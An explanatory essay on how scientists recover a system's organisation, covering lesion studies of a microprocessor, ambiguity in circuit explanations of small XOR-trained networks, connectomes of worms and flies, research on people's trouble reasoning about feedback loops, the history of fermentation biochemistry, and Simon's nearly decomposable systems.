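Brown (2014) had imagined a similar experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist takes a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and picks out the few with faulty displays. These all have damaged video cards, so she learns that the card is necessary for the display, but she is not much closer to knowing how the computer works.

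### Replies to the microprocessor study

Some neuroscientists thought the comparison unfair. Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading" in the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, pointing out that brains have far more redundancy than chips and respond more variably. But these differences are not a reason to trust the method, because they would make single removals harder to interpret in a brain.

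Sejnowski's better point is that a chip can run any program, whereas in the brain the software is the hardware. Nobody should expect a general-purpose chip to contain parts specialised for one game, but parts of a brain may well be specialised for recognising faces or controlling speech, so removing one could be more informative. Jonas and Kording partly anticipated this, since they thought their removals would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as the same sum.

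In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests a different experiment. An investigator could vary the voltages on a single transistor and quickly learn how it responds, do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the basic logic gates, and then move on to adders and other small circuits. With the wiring diagram, the investigator could fit these pieces together into the kind of description engineers use. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument from joint operation. A chip's organisation does show only when its parts work together, but an investigator can work up from small groups without testing a million combinations. Benster adds that this may not succeed with a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it divides neatly into modules.

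### When a removal does less damage than a cut

A fairer test of removals might use a system that nobody designed by hand. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscientists' tools on trained networks, where an experimenter can observe and alter everything. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran such an experiment on a small network that played *Space Invaders*. A process modelled on evolution had selected its connections. The network received 12 numbers describing the screen and chose one of six actions. It played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

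Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced the neurons one at a time and then cut the connections one at a time. Silencing neuron 0 had little effect on the score. Cutting the connection by which neuron 0 affected itself did more damage than any other single removal, even though silencing the neuron also disables that connection, along with its ten others. The connection probably limited the neuron's activity, so that cutting it made the neuron send harmful signals to the rest of the network, whereas silencing the neuron stopped all its signals.

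Neuroscientists have seen something similar in the Sprague effect, in which damage to one brain region disrupts a behaviour and damage to a second region partly or fully restores it. A researcher who tested only the first region would wrongly conclude that the behaviour cannot occur without it.

To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much difference each neuron made when various groups of other neurons had already been removed, and averaged the results. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important. A sample of 1,000 random orders of removal gave stable averages, so the figure of a million combinations for 20 parts overstates the work needed in practice, at least for a small network. The average shows how much a neuron matters, but not which other neurons it depends on. Finding that out takes further calculations that compare joint removals with single ones.

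### Different organisations that fit the same data

Different organisations can also produce the same behaviour. For example, the open chain of three inverters gives the same output as a single inverter. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and an engineer can build it from simpler gates in at least two ways.

In the first design, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NAND gate gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. An AND gate then gives 1 only if both of those gates do. In the second design, one gate detects when only A is 1, another detects when only B is 1, and an OR gate combines their outputs.

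| A | B | OR | NAND | First design's output | Only A | Only B | Second design's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical, so no test of inputs and outputs alone can distinguish the designs. Someone who can measure the intermediate values can easily tell them apart, because when both inputs are 0, the NAND gate in the first design gives 1, while both intermediate gates in the second give 0.

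In a trained network, even the intermediate values may not show which logic gate a neuron implements, because neurons take many values besides 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. Its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. An investigator who treats everything above 0.5 as a 1 will conclude that the neuron is an OR gate, while one who sets the cut-off at 1.5 will conclude that it is an AND gate, and the activations don't determine which cut-off is right.

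Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network can pass the standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for a computer to go through every possible circuit. For each circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether what was left still computed XOR without errors. Eighty-five circuits passed. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. That makes 45,543 explanations of one very small network, most of them incompatible with one another.

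Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from the two designs in the table and looking for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate gates. They tested each match by changing a gate's value in the design, making the corresponding change in the network and checking whether the two still gave the same output. They found 159 ways of placing the designs in the network that passed perfectly, including some for each design, so by this standard the network computes XOR in both ways.

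The team trained more networks on XOR and other simple gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the networks grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with designs. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to a design, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Many of these counts are too low because the team skipped the larger circuits to save time.

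Results from such tiny networks may not apply to large ones. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because less of the network was then available for each gate. A large model trained on many tasks might be less ambiguous for the same reason. However, the team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list all the circuits in a network of ordinary size, so researchers usually decide component by component what to include, and can make mistakes like the one about neuron 0.

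### Whether the rival explanations are really rivals

The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are equally good only by the tests they used. Deleting everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit can do the task alone, but the complete network may do it differently. Some of the 85 circuits could also be backups for one another, and if so, an accurate explanation would include several of them. Stricter tests would probably leave fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify anything it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation did not help much, because it did not narrow the options to one.

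Another reply is that perhaps any of several explanations will serve, if they all predict what the network will do and allow engineers to control it. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously, and it is reasonable for some purposes. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defends a stricter standard, on which an account of a neural circuit should preserve how the circuit computes its output as well as the output itself. An investigator who wants to know the organisation needs something closer to this standard, because outputs alone cannot distinguish the two XOR designs.

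Méloux and colleagues give good evidence that a mechanism can be hard to pin down even with complete access to it, but they do not show that its organisation is harder to establish than its parts. The 85 circuits differ in which neurons or connections they include, and the hundreds of interpretations of each circuit differ in what the neurons do, so the parts and their operations are uncertain too.

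### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The last argument is that even a complete map of connections omits much of the organisation, including how strong each connection is and when it acts. Neuroscientists call a map of the connections between neurons a connectome. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete connectome of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with around 300 neurons. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one slice to the next.

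Forty years later, biologists still cannot use this map to work out everything the worm does. The photographs show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, but they don't directly show how strong a synapse is, and often don't show whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what they had expected from the anatomy, partly because some signals bypassed the synapses.

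Crabs and lobsters show this more clearly, because the circuit is much smaller. A few neurons near the stomach produce a repeating rhythm in which three groups fire in a fixed order. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a huge number of versions of this circuit. The pattern of connections was based on the real animal's, but they varied the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the neurons. Most versions failed to produce the normal rhythm, so the pattern of connections was not enough to guarantee it.

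The strengths and electrical properties varied widely among the versions that produced the rhythm, so nobody could deduce the strengths from the rhythm, just as nobody could deduce the design of an XOR circuit from its outputs. But this variation also suggests that a biologist who only wants to explain the rhythm may not need the exact strengths in a particular animal, since many combinations would produce it. The biologist would still need to know which combinations work and why.

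### What connectomes can now predict

Recent work on the fruit fly is the best evidence that the argument from wiring diagrams can be overstated. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fly's whole brain, based on its connectome. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. Otherwise, all the neurons followed the same simple rule for when to fire. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the spread of activity correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding.

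Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the connectome but did not know many properties of the neurons and synapses. They estimated these by training the model to detect motion, much as engineers train an artificial network. The activity of the model's neurons then agreed with recordings from many earlier experiments, although the team had not trained it on them.

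These models show that a connectome can support accurate predictions without measurements of every connection's strength. But both groups of researchers supplemented the wiring diagram, Shiu and colleagues with synapse counts and likely transmitters, and Lappalainen and colleagues with an assumption about what the circuit was for. Their successes also concern particular behaviours, such as feeding and seeing motion, and do not show that either method would work equally well for everything a fly does.

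Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) used simulated networks, for which they knew the right answer, to examine how much a connectome leaves undetermined. They gave two networks the same connections but different neuron properties, and trained one to do the same task as the other. The trained network learned the task, but its internal activity often differed from the other's. When they also fitted it to recordings from a small number of the other network's neurons, the activity of its remaining neurons generally matched too. A wiring diagram and a few well-chosen recordings may therefore provide most of the information that a complete set of measurements would.

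The microprocessor raises a different difficulty, because Jonas and Kording knew every connection and exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. The simulation also ran the games accurately. Yet an algorithm that sorted some of the transistors by their connections found several "types" on a chip that has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording concluded that this kind of analysis came nowhere near explaining how the processor works. Someone can therefore know how every transistor is connected, and use that to predict everything the chip does, without seeing that a group of transistors forms an adder.

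### Which arguments hold for every system

Possible arrangements can be counted the same way for every system, but finding the actual one takes a great deal of work only if an investigator cannot test the links separately and knows of no constraints on them.

The argument from joint operation holds wherever the phenomenon depends on organisation, because separating the parts removes the information about how they fitted together. How hard it is to recover that information varies enormously, and tests on separate parts help far more with an engineer's circuit than with haemoglobin.

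The problem of rival organisations is also universal when an investigator has only inputs and outputs. For example, two inverters in a row cancel out, so an engineer can add any number of pairs to any wire in a logic circuit without changing what the circuit computes. Each pair adds only a short delay. Measuring the intermediate values rules out many rivals, but how many remain depends on the system and the tests. Méloux and colleagues' counts are for small networks and particular tests.

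Missing data on the strength and timing of connections is a serious difficulty in a worm and a smaller one in the parts of the fly that the new models cover. A trained neural network does not have this problem, because its file contains the exact strength of every connection and its program fixes the order of the calculations. Missing measurements therefore cannot explain any difficulty in understanding how such a network is organised.

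## Why people reason in chains, and when this fails

An investigator who has measured every connection in a system still has to work out what the connections do together. People usually begin with sequential reasoning, following one cause to one effect at a time until they reach the behaviour they want to explain. This works well for a row of dominoes but is less reliable when the system contains a feedback loop, a path by which a part's effect later returns to influence that part.

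Reasoning in a chain can fail with as few as three gears. If the gears stand in a row, each touching the next, and the first turns clockwise, then the second turns anticlockwise and the third clockwise. If the third gear is moved so that it also touches the first, the same steps still lead to the conclusion that the third turns clockwise. But it would then push the first gear anticlockwise, so the gears lock. Anyone who stops reasoning at the third gear will predict that all of them turn.

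Bechtel holds in *Biological Mechanisms* that people tend to think of mechanisms as linear pathways, in which each part passes its product to the next. This could mean that people start with a chain and correct it later, which does little harm, or that they keep the chain after they have reason to give it up. If they keep it, the cause might be limited working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once) or a mistaken belief about how causes work. The cause matters because pencil and paper should help with limited memory but won't correct a false belief.

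### Pulleys, one at a time

In 1992, the psychologist Mary Hegarty gave people diagrams of simple pulley systems and asked them how particular parts would move. She recorded how long they took to answer and where they looked. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, the participants worked out the motion one pulley at a time, even though all the pulleys in a real system start to move together when someone pulls the rope. The participants also found it considerably harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards.

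Hegarty called this process mental animation. In a later paper, *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, she points out that it is more complex than the tasks psychologists usually use to study mental images, such as imagining an object rotating. She also found that people with good spatial ability broke the pulley problems into pieces in the same way as people with poor spatial ability.

The pulley experiments are good evidence that people start by reasoning in chains, at least about machines like these. Each pulley passes its motion to the next, so reasoning in steps gives the right answer, and the experiments don't show that it is a mistake.

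Memory limits explain part of the pattern. In other experiments by Hegarty and Valerie Sims, remembering a visual pattern interfered with mental animation more than remembering verbal material did, which suggests that people use a limited visual memory to animate a diagram. But memory alone does not as easily explain why reasoning backward is harder, since a backward question can involve the same pulleys. People seem to keep track of the direction of the causes as well as their number.

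People also have ways around the limit. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke, 2025) describes mechanical reasoning as a mixture of mental simulation and rules of thumb, such as the rule that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt turn in the same direction. A similar rule solves the gear problem. Touching gears turn in opposite directions, so a closed ring with an odd number of gears must lock. Somebody who knows this can tell that a ring of seven gears is stuck without having to imagine it.

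### Aquariums and political arguments

Pulleys are all in plain view and each has an obvious job, but an aquarium is less tidy. In 2004, Cindy Hmelo-Silver and Merav Green Pfeffer compared how schoolchildren, trainee teachers and experts described one. They sorted what each person said into structures, behaviours and functions. A structure is a part, such as a fish or a filter. A behaviour is how a part does its work, which is close to an operation, and a function is what the part is for. The schoolchildren and trainee teachers named many of the same structures as the experts but said much less about behaviours and functions.

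A follow-up study added human biology. Hmelo-Silver reports in a 2010 essay published by SERC, a science-education centre, that novices again spoke mostly of structures, occasionally of functions and rarely of behaviours. Their accounts tended to centre on a single structure, such as the lungs or the fish.

Both studies fit the idea that people learn a system's parts more easily than how the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about reasoning in chains. Someone who names a fish and a filter without connecting them is not yet reasoning in a chain. The experts also knew more, and someone who has never heard of the bacteria in the filter cannot describe how they make fish waste less poisonous.

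For *Structure of Decision* (1976), Robert Axelrod and his colleagues went through records of what political leaders and advisers had said and drew each causal claim as an arrow from one factor to another. The resulting maps hardly ever contained a loop. A minister might say, for instance, that more troops would bring order and that order would bring trade, but not that trade would change the number of troops needed.

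The weakness of this method is that it measures only what people assert. A politician arguing for a policy may see that its effects will come back to cause trouble but not want to mention it. Axelrod's maps show that loops were rare in political argument, but it is harder to say whether they were equally rare in the politicians' private thinking.

### Drawing a day as a line

Kastens and Shipley (2023), in *How does the Human Mind Think and Learn about Feedback Loops?*, found no established body of research on this subject, so they assembled relevant experiments from other parts of psychology. In one, Barbara Tversky's team gave undergraduates a description of four events and asked for a simple diagram. The events formed either a sequence that ends, such as breaking eggs, adding milk, stirring and frying, or a cycle, such as waking up, going to work, coming home and going to sleep.

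More than 95% of the students who read about a sequence correctly drew a line with an end, but only 20% of those who read about a cycle drew a line that returned to the start. The team tried several ways of making the repetition more obvious, but even with the most effective one, over 40% drew a line that did not return. In their own pilot studies, Kastens and Shipley gave undergraduates a short story containing a loop, and the most common mistake in the students' diagrams was leaving the loop open.

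The first result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because a line from waking to sleeping correctly depicts one day. The pilot studies are more relevant, but preliminary. Kastens and Shipley also acknowledge that the preference for lines may be a feature of Western cultures.

They offer two explanations for why people have trouble with loops. One is that working memory holds only about three to five items, so even the smallest loop, with two parts and two links, nearly fills it. But by the same count a chain of three parts and two links has five items, and it would be odd if people found that harder than a loop of two parts. Memory also has little to do with the drawing task, where closing the loop takes one more stroke of the pen.

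The other explanation, which Neil Stillings proposed in 2012, is that people confuse causation with order in time. They expect that if A happened before B, A may have caused B but B cannot have caused A. This is true of single events but not of parts that act repeatedly, because A can affect B today and B can affect A tomorrow. Stillings's idea fits the drawings better than the memory explanation does, but it is still a hypothesis, and both causes could easily operate together.

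People may also miss a link before they try to connect it to others. In an experiment by Yaakov Kareev, 56 students drew red and green envelopes from a bag and guessed which of two marks was on the coin inside. By the last quarter of 128 envelopes, their guesses implied a more positive relation between colour and mark than the one they had seen. If the bias is general, investigators will be slower to notice that more of one thing leads to less of another, and many loops depend on such links.

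Kastens and Shipley cite a long series of experiments by Deanna Kuhn in which people who had a plausible explanation of why A should cause B tended to keep believing it when the data suggested otherwise. Kuhn studied single causes rather than chains, but each link in a chain depends on an explanation of this kind.

### Beer and department stores

The beer distribution game, which John Sterman reported on in 1989, puts people inside a system with loops and delays. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next and waits some weeks for it. Customers' orders rise once near the beginning and then stay the same. The players' orders and stocks nevertheless swung widely, and the swings tended to grow with distance from the customer. Sterman compared the players' orders with a simple ordering rule and concluded that the players paid too little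 attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

The effect of this mistake is easy to work out on paper. Suppose a shop sells 4 crates a week, wants 20 in stock, and receives each order two weeks after placing it. One week the manager finds only 12 crates and orders the usual 4 plus the missing 8. A week later, the stock is still 12 because the extra crates have not come, so the manager orders another 12. If the manager goes on ordering 4 crates plus any shortfall, or fewer when there is a surplus, the weekly stock is

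12, 12, 20, 28, 28, 24, 20, 16, 16, 20, 24, 24, 20, 16, …

and it swings between 16 and 24 from then on, although the shop sells exactly 4 crates every week. A manager who remembers in the second week that 8 extra crates are on the way will order only 4. The stock then returns to 20 and stays there.

Sterman's players had produced the swings themselves, but after the game many of them thought that customer demand must have gone up and down. That is a chain account, in which the effects of a cause outside the system pass from one player to the next.

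In 2014, Rachel Croson, Karen Donohue, Elena Katok and Sterman ran the game with constant customer demand and told every player what it was. Orders still swung in many teams. Croson and her colleagues argued that players may order extra because they don't trust the others to order sensibly. Some of the instability may therefore come from reasonable doubts about the other players rather than a failure to understand the loop.

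In 2009, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman studied a simpler problem. They gave people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute, and asked when the store had the most people in it. Many well-educated adults got this wrong, although they could read off when the most people entered. The number inside is

*N*<sub>now</sub> = *N*<sub>start</sub> + (everyone who has entered) − (everyone who has left),

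so it keeps growing as long as more people enter than leave. Suppose 10, 20, 15, 10 and 5 people enter in five successive minutes, and 5, 8, 12, 12 and 12 leave. Most people enter in the second minute, but the store is fullest at the end of the third, with 20 more people than at the start. A common error was to assume that the number inside follows the number coming in, and to pick the moment when the flow was greatest.

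Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman concluded that the error did not come from poor graph-reading, lack of motivation or limited mental capacity. This counts against limited memory as a general explanation for why people misjudge systems that change over time. But the store contains no feedback loop, because how full it is does not affect how many people leave. The error may also be easier to correct than they thought. In 2016, Helen Fischer and Gonzalez found that people did better when the task encouraged them to look at the overall pattern instead of single points.

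### How biochemists found the loops in fermentation

Biochemists took about four decades to work out how the steps of fermentation depend on one another, even though scientists have years to correct a first idea and colleagues to help. Fermentation is the process by which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In 1897, Eduard Buchner found that a yeast extract could ferment sugar without living cells, and others set out to list the intermediates, the substances that sugar becomes on the way to alcohol. Bechtel reports that these early biochemists generally assumed that reactions in living things follow one another in a line.

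Fermentation researchers required that yeast be able to ferment a proposed intermediate as quickly as sugar. *Building Interlevel Theories* (Bechtel, 1986) describes this test as a standard maxim of the field. The test makes sense if fermentation is a chain, because a substance partway along has fewer steps to go.

Phosphate's role in fermentation did not fit a simple chain of reactions. Arthur Harden and William Young found that fermentation in yeast juice soon slowed down, and that adding phosphate sped it up for a while, producing extra carbon dioxide in proportion to the phosphate added. The phosphate ended up attached to sugar in a compound called hexosediphosphate, but yeast juice fermented this compound so slowly that it failed the usual test for an intermediate. In 1908, Harden and Young proposed that attaching phosphate to one sugar molecule helped another to break up, after which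 the phosphate slowly came loose and could be used again. Their proposal already included a phosphate cycle, but placed it outside the main pathway.

The test had misled them because, according to Bechtel, making the juice had destroyed enzymes that the compound needed. He adds that the maxim could mislead researchers whenever a system was more than a linear sequence of reactions.

Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed the most widely supported scheme in 1914. It did not involve phosphate. Sugar split into two molecules of methylglyoxal, which were converted to alcohol through pyruvic acid and acetaldehyde. Methylglyoxal failed the same test as hexosediphosphate, because living yeast could not ferment it. This time biochemists blamed the experiment, arguing that a substance added from outside might behave differently from one made inside the cell. The scheme remained in favour for about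 twenty years.

The solution came from studying muscle, which breaks sugar down by nearly the same reactions but ends with lactic acid. Gustav Embden found that muscle juice produced lactic acid and phosphoric acid in equal proportions, which suggested that both came from one compound. By 1933 he had proposed a pathway in which the intermediates carried phosphate through most of the steps. His evidence was weak in places, and some of it was not new, since another chemist had already identified one of the key compounds but thought it was a by-product.

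Meanwhile, Otto Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann worked out what the phosphate was doing. In 1929, Lohmann had isolated ATP, a compound that releases a lot of energy when it gives up phosphate. Cyrus Fiske and Yellapragada Subbarow isolated it independently. In 1932, Meyerhof and Lohmann proposed that sugar takes up phosphate from ATP early in the process, and that the later breakdown of the sugar provides the energy to rebuild the ATP. Over the next few years, other biochemists identified the steps that return phosphate to ATP. In the modern account, the cell uses two molecules of ATP for each sugar molecule at the beginning and makes four later, so a cell with no ATP cannot start the process even if it has plenty of sugar.

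Another loop involves NAD<sup>+</sup>, a carrier that picks up hydrogen partway along the pathway. The last step removes the hydrogen so the carrier can be used again. The cell has a limited supply of NAD<sup>+</sup>, so if the last step stops, the middle soon stops too. *Rethinking glycolysis* (Bar-Even, 2012) describes the same arrangement in terms of electrons, which one molecule gives up and a product of that molecule finally accepts.

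Nobody could have drawn the ATP loop before 1929, because ATP was unknown until then, and damaged yeast juice would have misled even a biochemist who was looking for loops. Neuberg and Kerb's scheme did contain a small cycle, which they needed to balance the chemistry. This history is often read as people clinging to a chain, and the double standard over methylglyoxal does look like that, but clinging doesn't explain all of it.

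Biochemists sometimes arrived at a cycle by following a chain of reactions to a dead end. In 1920, Thorsten Thunberg was trying to put several acids in order by removing a pair of hydrogen atoms from one after another. He got from succinic acid to acetic acid and stopped, because acetic acid cannot lose two hydrogens in that way. He then suggested that two molecules of acetic acid each lose one hydrogen and join to form succinic acid, where he had started. The joining step turned out to be wrong, but in 1937 Hans Krebs and William Johnson found a better way to complete the cycle, now known as the citric acid cycle. Bechtel notes that chemists like these only wanted a complete pathway and were not looking for cycles.

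### Signs that a chain account has failed

If a late step alters an earlier one, the system is not a simple chain. In the breakdown of sugar, for example, late steps produce ATP, which also drives the first steps. Bechtel describes a mutant yeast that shows how much this can matter. In normal yeast, one of the early products indirectly slows the enzyme that makes it, which keeps ATP from driving the first steps too fast. The mutant lacks this control, so early products accumulate and the yeast fails to grow, although it has plenty of sugar and the rest of the pathway is intact. Someone who treated the pathway as a chain would expect the mutant simply to ferment faster.

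To test whether a late step affects earlier ones, an investigator can alter the late step, hold the input constant and watch whether any earlier step changes what it does. A build-up of material is not enough to show this, because material collects in front of a blocked step in any chain. Meyerhof, for example, found that hexosediphosphate accumulated when he poisoned the breakdown of sugar with fluoride.

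A chain account is also doubtful if removing a supposedly necessary step changes nothing. In the 1920s, most physiologists thought that making lactic acid powered muscle contraction. Einar Lundsgaard then found that muscles poisoned with iodoacetate could contract without producing lactic acid. They broke down phosphocreatine, a phosphate compound, until it ran out and they went stiff. This result showed that the supposed chain was wrong, but not that there was a loop. Something else may simply be able to do the missing step's job, as one kidney can when a person loses the other.

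A system with a loop can also oscillate under a steady input. The open chain of three inverters settles when its input is constant, but the same inverters connected in a ring keep changing. The manager's stock of crates also oscillated. A chain can't do this if each of its parts settles under a constant input, because the first part settles, then the second, and so on to the end. *Computational approaches to cellular rhythms* (Goldbeter, 2002) attributes oscillations in genetic and metabolic networks to the ways in which cells regulate themselves. Goldbeter's examples elsewhere include the breakdown of sugar in yeast, which biochemists first drew as a line.

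If a system oscillates, it probably contains a loop, but the oscillation doesn't show where the loop is. A pacemaker at the start of a chain will make everything after it oscillate, and the loop may lie wholly inside the pacemaker. The absence of oscillation is even weaker evidence, because many loops hold a system steady, and a system full of them can appear to change very little until someone disturbs it.

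### Why a chain is often worth drawing first

A return effect may be too weak to matter. Suppose part A receives an input *I*, part B's activity is *a* times A's, and B sends *r* times its own activity back to A. Once the activity has settled,

*A* = *I* + *rB* = *I* + *arA*, so *A* = *I*/(1 − *ar*).

Someone who ignores the return will predict that *A* = *I*. If *ar* is 0.02, the true value is about 2% higher, which many experiments would not detect. If *ar* is 0.5, the true value is twice the prediction.

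A return effect can also be strong but slow. Running raises the heart rate within seconds, while months of training lower the resting heart rate. A physiologist explaining what happens during a single run can leave out the effects of training. Some systems really are chains over the period that matters. For example, within one pass through a transformer, no layer sends anything back to an earlier one.

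Chains are also useful for learning, because students would probably make little progress if they started with the whole system. *Catalysis and the Use of Energy by Cells*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton cell biology textbook, first introduces enzymes that act in series and then explains that the resulting pathways link up into a maze.

*Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* gives a more general defence of simplifying assumptions. People have limited memory, attention and patience, so they must narrow down a hard problem by assuming something about the answer. These assumptions fail systematically, in just the cases where they are false, and a failure can be as revealing as a success. Thunberg's trouble with acetic acid is a good example, because it occurred exactly where the reactions stopped following a straight chain.

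The defence does not extend to phenomena that depend on cycles, because there the return effects are what the investigator is trying to explain. Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, argues that living organisms maintain themselves through such cycles, so operations carried out in sequence cannot explain how they do it.

### What diagrams and simulations add

Suppose four sentences describe the links in a small system: A excites C, D inhibits A, B excites D, and C excites B. To find out whether there is a loop, the reader has to start with A, see that it affects C, search for a sentence that begins with C, and continue until D leads back to A. In a diagram that shows each part once, each arrow starts where the last one ended, so the loop is visible as a closed path.

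Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon analysed this advantage in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They compared how much work it takes to use diagrams and texts that contain the same information. A diagram groups information by location, so what a reader needs for the next step is often beside what they have just used. The reader therefore searches less and can recognise patterns that a text leaves implicit.

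Diagrams help only if they show the loop. According to Bechtel, biochemists usually draw fermentation as a line from glucose to alcohol, with NAD<sup>+</sup> off to one side. Every reaction in the diagram can be correct, but a reader who follows only the main line will miss how NAD<sup>+</sup> connects the last step to the middle one.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that readers who animate a diagram mentally tend to lose track of the changes once several parts affect one another. An animated diagram leaves them less to imagine. But Kaiser (1992) found that animation improved people's sense of whether a motion was physically natural only when a single dimension of information mattered. Kaiser studied moving objects rather than diagrams of mechanisms, but the finding is a reason not to expect too much from animating diagrams.

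A simulation calculates every change at every step, so it can settle questions that are beyond unaided reasoning. For example, biologists had proposed that cells keep daily time with a feedback loop. It was easy to see that such a loop could produce a rise and fall, but much harder to see whether the rhythm would continue or die away. In 1995, Goldbeter built a computer model of the loop and found that, with biologically plausible values, the rhythm could continue indefinitely.

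In *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this kind of account a dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers first identify parts and operations in the laboratory, then use a model to find out how they behave together. A simulation can reduce how much an investigator has to remember, but the investigator still has to decide which links to include. For example, a computer model of Neuberg and Kerb's scheme would have left out phosphate because the scheme itself did.

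## When a system can be studied part by part

An investigator can most safely leave out the weak links. In some systems, the parts form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such systems nearly decomposable. Each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so an investigator needs to know their averages or totals but can ignore the details inside them.

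### Four cubicles in two rooms

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms may still differ. A few days later, the temperature will be nearly the same throughout the building.

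A version with two rooms and four cubicles is small enough to work out by hand. Cubicles A1 and A2 share one room, B1 and B2 share the other, and the wall separates A1 from B1 and A2 from B2. At each step, a cubicle closes 0.4 of its temperature difference with its roommate and 0.01 of its difference with its counterpart next door. For A1,

A1<sub>next</sub> = A1 + 0.4(A2 − A1) + 0.01(B1 − A1),

and the same rule applies to the others.

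| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Differences within a room shrink by about 80% a step, because each cubicle's value moves 40% of the way towards the other's and the wall has little effect. The gap between the two rooms' averages shrinks by only 2% a step, so it takes about 34 steps to halve.

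If we ignore the second room, we predict that A1 will be at 22 degrees after one step, which is only 0.2 degrees too high. After 100 steps, the prediction is more than four degrees too high. But by then the two cubicles in each room are at the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures.

Suppose heat passes through the wall as easily as through a partition, so that 0.01 becomes 0.4. After one step A1 is at 15.6 degrees, but someone who ignores the second room would still predict 22. The gap between the rooms' averages now shrinks by 80% a step, so there is no period in which each room settles separately.

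If the partitions had been the better insulators, the natural groups would have been A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. An investigator therefore has to identify the groups by how strongly the parts interact, and these groups may not match the layout. Simon notes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances.

Simon acknowledged that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature. Forces within a molecule, for example, are generally stronger than forces between molecules. He thought an economy fits the description too, except that consumption has strong links to most industries. A transformer's residual stream presents a similar difficulty because all the layers share it.

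### Decomposition and localisation as a strategy

Investigators usually don't know in advance whether a system is nearly decomposable. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe how biologists often start by assuming that the system is nearly decomposable. They divide its activity into operations, look for the part that performs each one, and revise their account when it fails. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, defends this strategy as a heuristic, or fallible shortcut.

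Researchers often begin with direct localisation, which assigns a whole ability to one part. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. Even if he was right, this locates speech production without explaining how it works. In 1874, Carl Wernicke identified several operations involved in language and assigned them to different areas, an example of complex localisation. Bechtel (1997) writes in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that researchers using complex localisation assume the operations run one after another, but frequently go on to discover feedback. He and Richardson call a system with such feedback an integrated system.

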